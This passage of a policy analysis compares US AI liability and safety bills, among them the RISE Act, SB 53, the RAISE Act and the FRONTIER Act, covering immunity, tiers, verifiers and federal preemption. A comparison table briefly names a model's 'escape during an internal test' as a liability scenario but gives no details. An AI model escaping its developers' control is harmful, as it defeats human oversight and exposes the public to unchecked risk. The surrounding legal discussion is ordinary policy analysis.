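California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have put a similar idea into law. State-approved private organisations would have certified AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the legislature.

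### Immunity in return for disclosure

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would require less of developers. It would protect a developer from claims over its model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, testing and limits, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer would also have to tell professionals how the model is known to fail, but the bill would not require anyone to check whether the model was safe.

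Suppose a doctor relies on a model that miscalculates a child's dose. The family could sue the doctor for malpractice but usually not the developer. The developer's immunity doesn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it depends on keeping the documents up to date. If the developer discovered the dosing problem on 1 March, it would have until 31 March to update them. If a child was hurt on 10 April because the update was missing, the family could sue the developer, but for the same injury on 20 March they would have to prove recklessness or wilful misconduct.

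The bill counts a false answer as an error only if a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm. A developer seeking immunity might therefore argue that the harm was foreseeable, which is the opposite of what defendants normally argue. The definition of an error also includes any failure of the product to do something it is claimed to do, which would cover many false answers whose harm was not foreseeable.

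Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, tentatively supported the RISE Act, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). He objected that a company could opt out by accepting liability and keeping its specification secret. The companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to opt out, so the bill is a poor substitute for mandatory disclosure.

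Illinois bill SB 3444 would also limit developers' liability in exchange for disclosure, but only for catastrophes, such as $1 billion in property damage. Ball's version with a damage limit would do almost the reverse, protecting developers only when the damage is below $500 million. If a state adopted both, a certified developer that had published its reports could face an ordinary negligence claim over misuse that destroyed $700 million of property, but not over misuse that destroyed $100 million or $2 billion.

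The table compares what happens to the developer in two kinds of case.

| Design | What the developer must do | Chemical plant accident | Escape during an internal test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARCH Act | Nothing can earn an exemption | Strictly liable | Strictly liable only if the harm is catastrophic |
| Aguirre's safety case | Get approval of a case showing negligible expected harm | Victims must prove fault | Victims must prove fault |
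| Ball's certificate | Pass a private audit every year | Immune unless reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Not protected |
| RISE Act | Publish documents and warnings | Not protected, since no professional was serving a client | Not protected |
| SB 3444 | Publish safety reports | Protected unless intentional or reckless | Protected only if the harm is catastrophic |

### State laws that grade duties without grading liability

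The frontier AI laws that states have passed use tiers to set what developers must publish and report. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and violations can bring fines of $1 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

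Breaking SB 53 would rarely prove negligence in a private suit. If a developer failed to publish a report, the people suing would have to show that publishing it would have prevented the harm. A developer's failure to follow its own safety framework would be more useful evidence, because the framework describes precautions that the developer itself thought necessary.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It banned the deployment of frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) lists this ban under "Strict Liability", which is misleading because whether a risk is unreasonable is close to the question a jury answers in a negligence case. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act to Governor for Signature* explains that, under the Act, a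 developer would be liable for critical harm caused by another person only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor in enabling the harm or making it more likely.

New York's governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one focused on transparency and drops the ban. It keeps a statement about due care that matches the one in California's findings. A victim's lawyer could quote this statement to a judge, but the statement itself creates no duty.

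The Office of Rep. Trahan groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes that a new federal bill is meant to override.

### The FRONTIER Act's three classes of developer

That federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would also make it a crime to wilfully defy an emergency order. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Its tiers are the most detailed of any in these laws and bills, but they apply to companies rather than models.

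| Class | Size, measured over 36 months | Main added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

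A company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to leave the lowest class, so a start-up that has spent $8 billion on AI but sells nothing stays there, however dangerous its model is. The official in charge of the thresholds can raise them but not lower them.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is easier to meet than the Hand test for negligence. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits and $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if the developer had skipped a $1 million precaution that could halve the risk. A court should therefore give a verifier's favourable report limited weight when it decides whether the developer took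 reasonable care.

An unfavourable report would be much more useful to victims. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and keep the full version for at least five years. The bill exempts the reports from public-records requests, but a court can still order a developer to produce them. The five-year minimum is slightly too short for the ARCH Act, which gives victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

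The verifier can't stop a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. For less urgent problems, it recommends corrections, and the developer must explain what it plans to do. The penalties apply to a developer that fails to hire the verifier, give it access or respond to it, but they don't clearly apply to one that refuses to make a recommended correction. Liability could fill that gap, because a jury would probably be harsh on a developer that rejected a warning and then had the accident the verifier had warned about.

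The verifier would be immune from victims' lawsuits unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. The bill gives developers no such immunity.

### Would federal law block a state ARCH Act?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would therefore override most of the California and New York laws. A state might argue that an obligation already in force isn't "new". But the section also forbids states to enforce such laws, and the official summary lists existing laws as targets, so that argument would probably fail.

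The FRONTIER Act would leave most state tort law in place because it preserves general laws that don't single out AI developers, including ordinary negligence and product liability law. A developer might still object to a claim that it negligently failed to warn the public about a model's test results, because the claim concerns disclosure. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court treated tort duties as state "requirements", the same word the Act uses. The exception for general laws should defeat this objection, which might otherwise succeed.

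The ARCH Act couldn't use the exception, because the Act applies only to frontier developers. It probably wouldn't need to, since a duty to pay for catastrophic harm isn't a duty to disclose, audit or report, and so falls outside all three areas. A developer's best textual argument against the Act would come from another exception, which lets states regulate how people use AI if they impose no obligations on developers over training or release. But that condition limits only the exception and doesn't create a fourth banned area.

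A developer could also argue that strict liability would interfere with Congress's plan, even if the bill doesn't expressly forbid it. The best precedent against this argument is *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Plutonium from a federally licensed plant had contaminated Karen Silkwood, a worker there, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. States had no power to regulate nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court held that they could still award damages because Congress had expected tort claims to continue alongside federal licensing. The FRONTIER Act regulates less than nuclear licensing does, so the argument for preserving state liability is stronger.

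Other parts of the Future of Life Institute's programme are more open to legal challenge. Under the ARCH Act, a state attorney general could ask a court to halt a model's development, which might conflict with a federal decision to let it continue. The institute's companion product liability bill would require developers to keep test results and logs and produce them in lawsuits, and a developer could argue that this is a disclosure rule. Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating that the section doesn't affect state laws on liability for harm.

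The final law might override more state law than the FRONTIER Act would. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the act as one part of the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two members. An Institute for Law & AI commentary on that draft says Trahan had accepted "broad preemption of state AI laws" as a compromise. If Congress recombines the parts, a wider preemption clause could affect liability too.

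### Advocates of using both tools

Safety groups generally want permits or mandatory tests as well as liability because they don't trust companies or courts to act in time. The Future of Life Institute (2026) writes in its summary of the ARCH Act, "We can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care." That argument supports inspections as much as it supports strict liability. In 2024, the institute recommended secure testing of the most powerful systems and those that could help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as liability rules and licences.

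When Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, announced the 2024 bill, he argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk. In 2025 he described the new bill's audits as "a second pair of eyes" on the largest systems.

A draft bill published by U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn also pairs a mandatory evaluation programme for advanced AI with liability for developers and deployers. Its liability title uses the same headings as the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act, which suggests that Blackburn combined that bill with a testing requirement.

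### Critics of prior approval

People who prefer liability to prior approval argue that the law should respond to harm and leave the technology alone. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, gives the example of an employer who rejects a job candidate because of race. The candidate suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm, so existing discrimination law should apply. This is also an argument against tiered liability, which makes the legal rule depend on the tool. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because an AI model might help a technician blow up a chemical plant in a way that no spreadsheet could.

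Weil prefers liability for a different reason: nobody in government yet knows what safety rules to write. Ball's earlier paper called tort liability badly suited to frontier AI development, but his view seems to have moved toward liability during 2025. His draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), aims to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a means of governing AI, while pausing a patchwork of precautionary rules for three years.

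Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" in a statement quoted by thezvi. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts are more suspicious of these than of penalties imposed afterwards. The objection depends on whether a model or its output is speech, which the Supreme Court hasn't decided. If it is, the bill would be most vulnerable because of the discretion it gives the agency. Officials would score each applicant partly on its reputation, and courts have struck down speech permits that depended on officials' personal judgement.

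thezvi dismissed Duffield's statement as the kind of thing Cato always says, but he shares the worry about discretion. He fears that a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and that officials could favour insiders. Fixed technical requirements would answer both complaints, though companies could then satisfy the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

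Neil Chilson, writing in *Reason*, accused the bill of covering harmless systems such as weather models. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts them. thezvi's reading doesn't fully support either of them. Small systems would have no duties, but larger weather models would still have the light burden of the short application form.

### What developers support

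OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 supports liability for severe harms and rejects a blanket safe harbour. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reported support for Illinois's SB 3444, which would limit liability for those harms. OpenAI could reply that the bill's protection isn't blanket, since a developer must publish safety reports and avoid recklessness. But California already requires large developers to publish similar documents, so the first condition would add little to their obligations. The second would still limit the liability of developers who were careless but not reckless, and their victims, who have the most ordinary kind of tort claim, would lose much of their protection.

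Anthropic has emphasised testing, and in October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and its effect on victims depends heavily on how broadly that clause applies. Anthropic said the clause's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had earlier helped develop the idea of competing private regulators on which Ball based his certificates, but that doesn't show Anthropic supports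 immunity.

### The bills in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's rewritten RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Congress appears to have passed none of the federal bills. AIP's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction on 12 June 2025. The ARCH Act and the Center for AI Policy's bills are still only templates for legislators to copy.

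The federal government has begun to control releases without a licensing statute. In a June 2026 executive order, the administration asked developers for access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not intend to require a licence. The same month, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic blocked access for all users. According to a Cato Institute article, the administration gave no public explanation. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

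Because an informal review already exists, legislators are no longer choosing between prior approval and none. That review can delay a dangerous model, but it gives victims almost nothing to use in court, because there are no published conditions for a developer to break and no audit report for a lawyer to request. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The review doesn't give developers a clear defence either, although a developer that had cooperated would surely cite that to the jury.

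The FRONTIER Act would replace part of this system with written orders, deadlines and court review. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency procedure. Officials who gave a different reason, or no reason, might still be able to use export controls, because the developer would first have to prove why they had acted.
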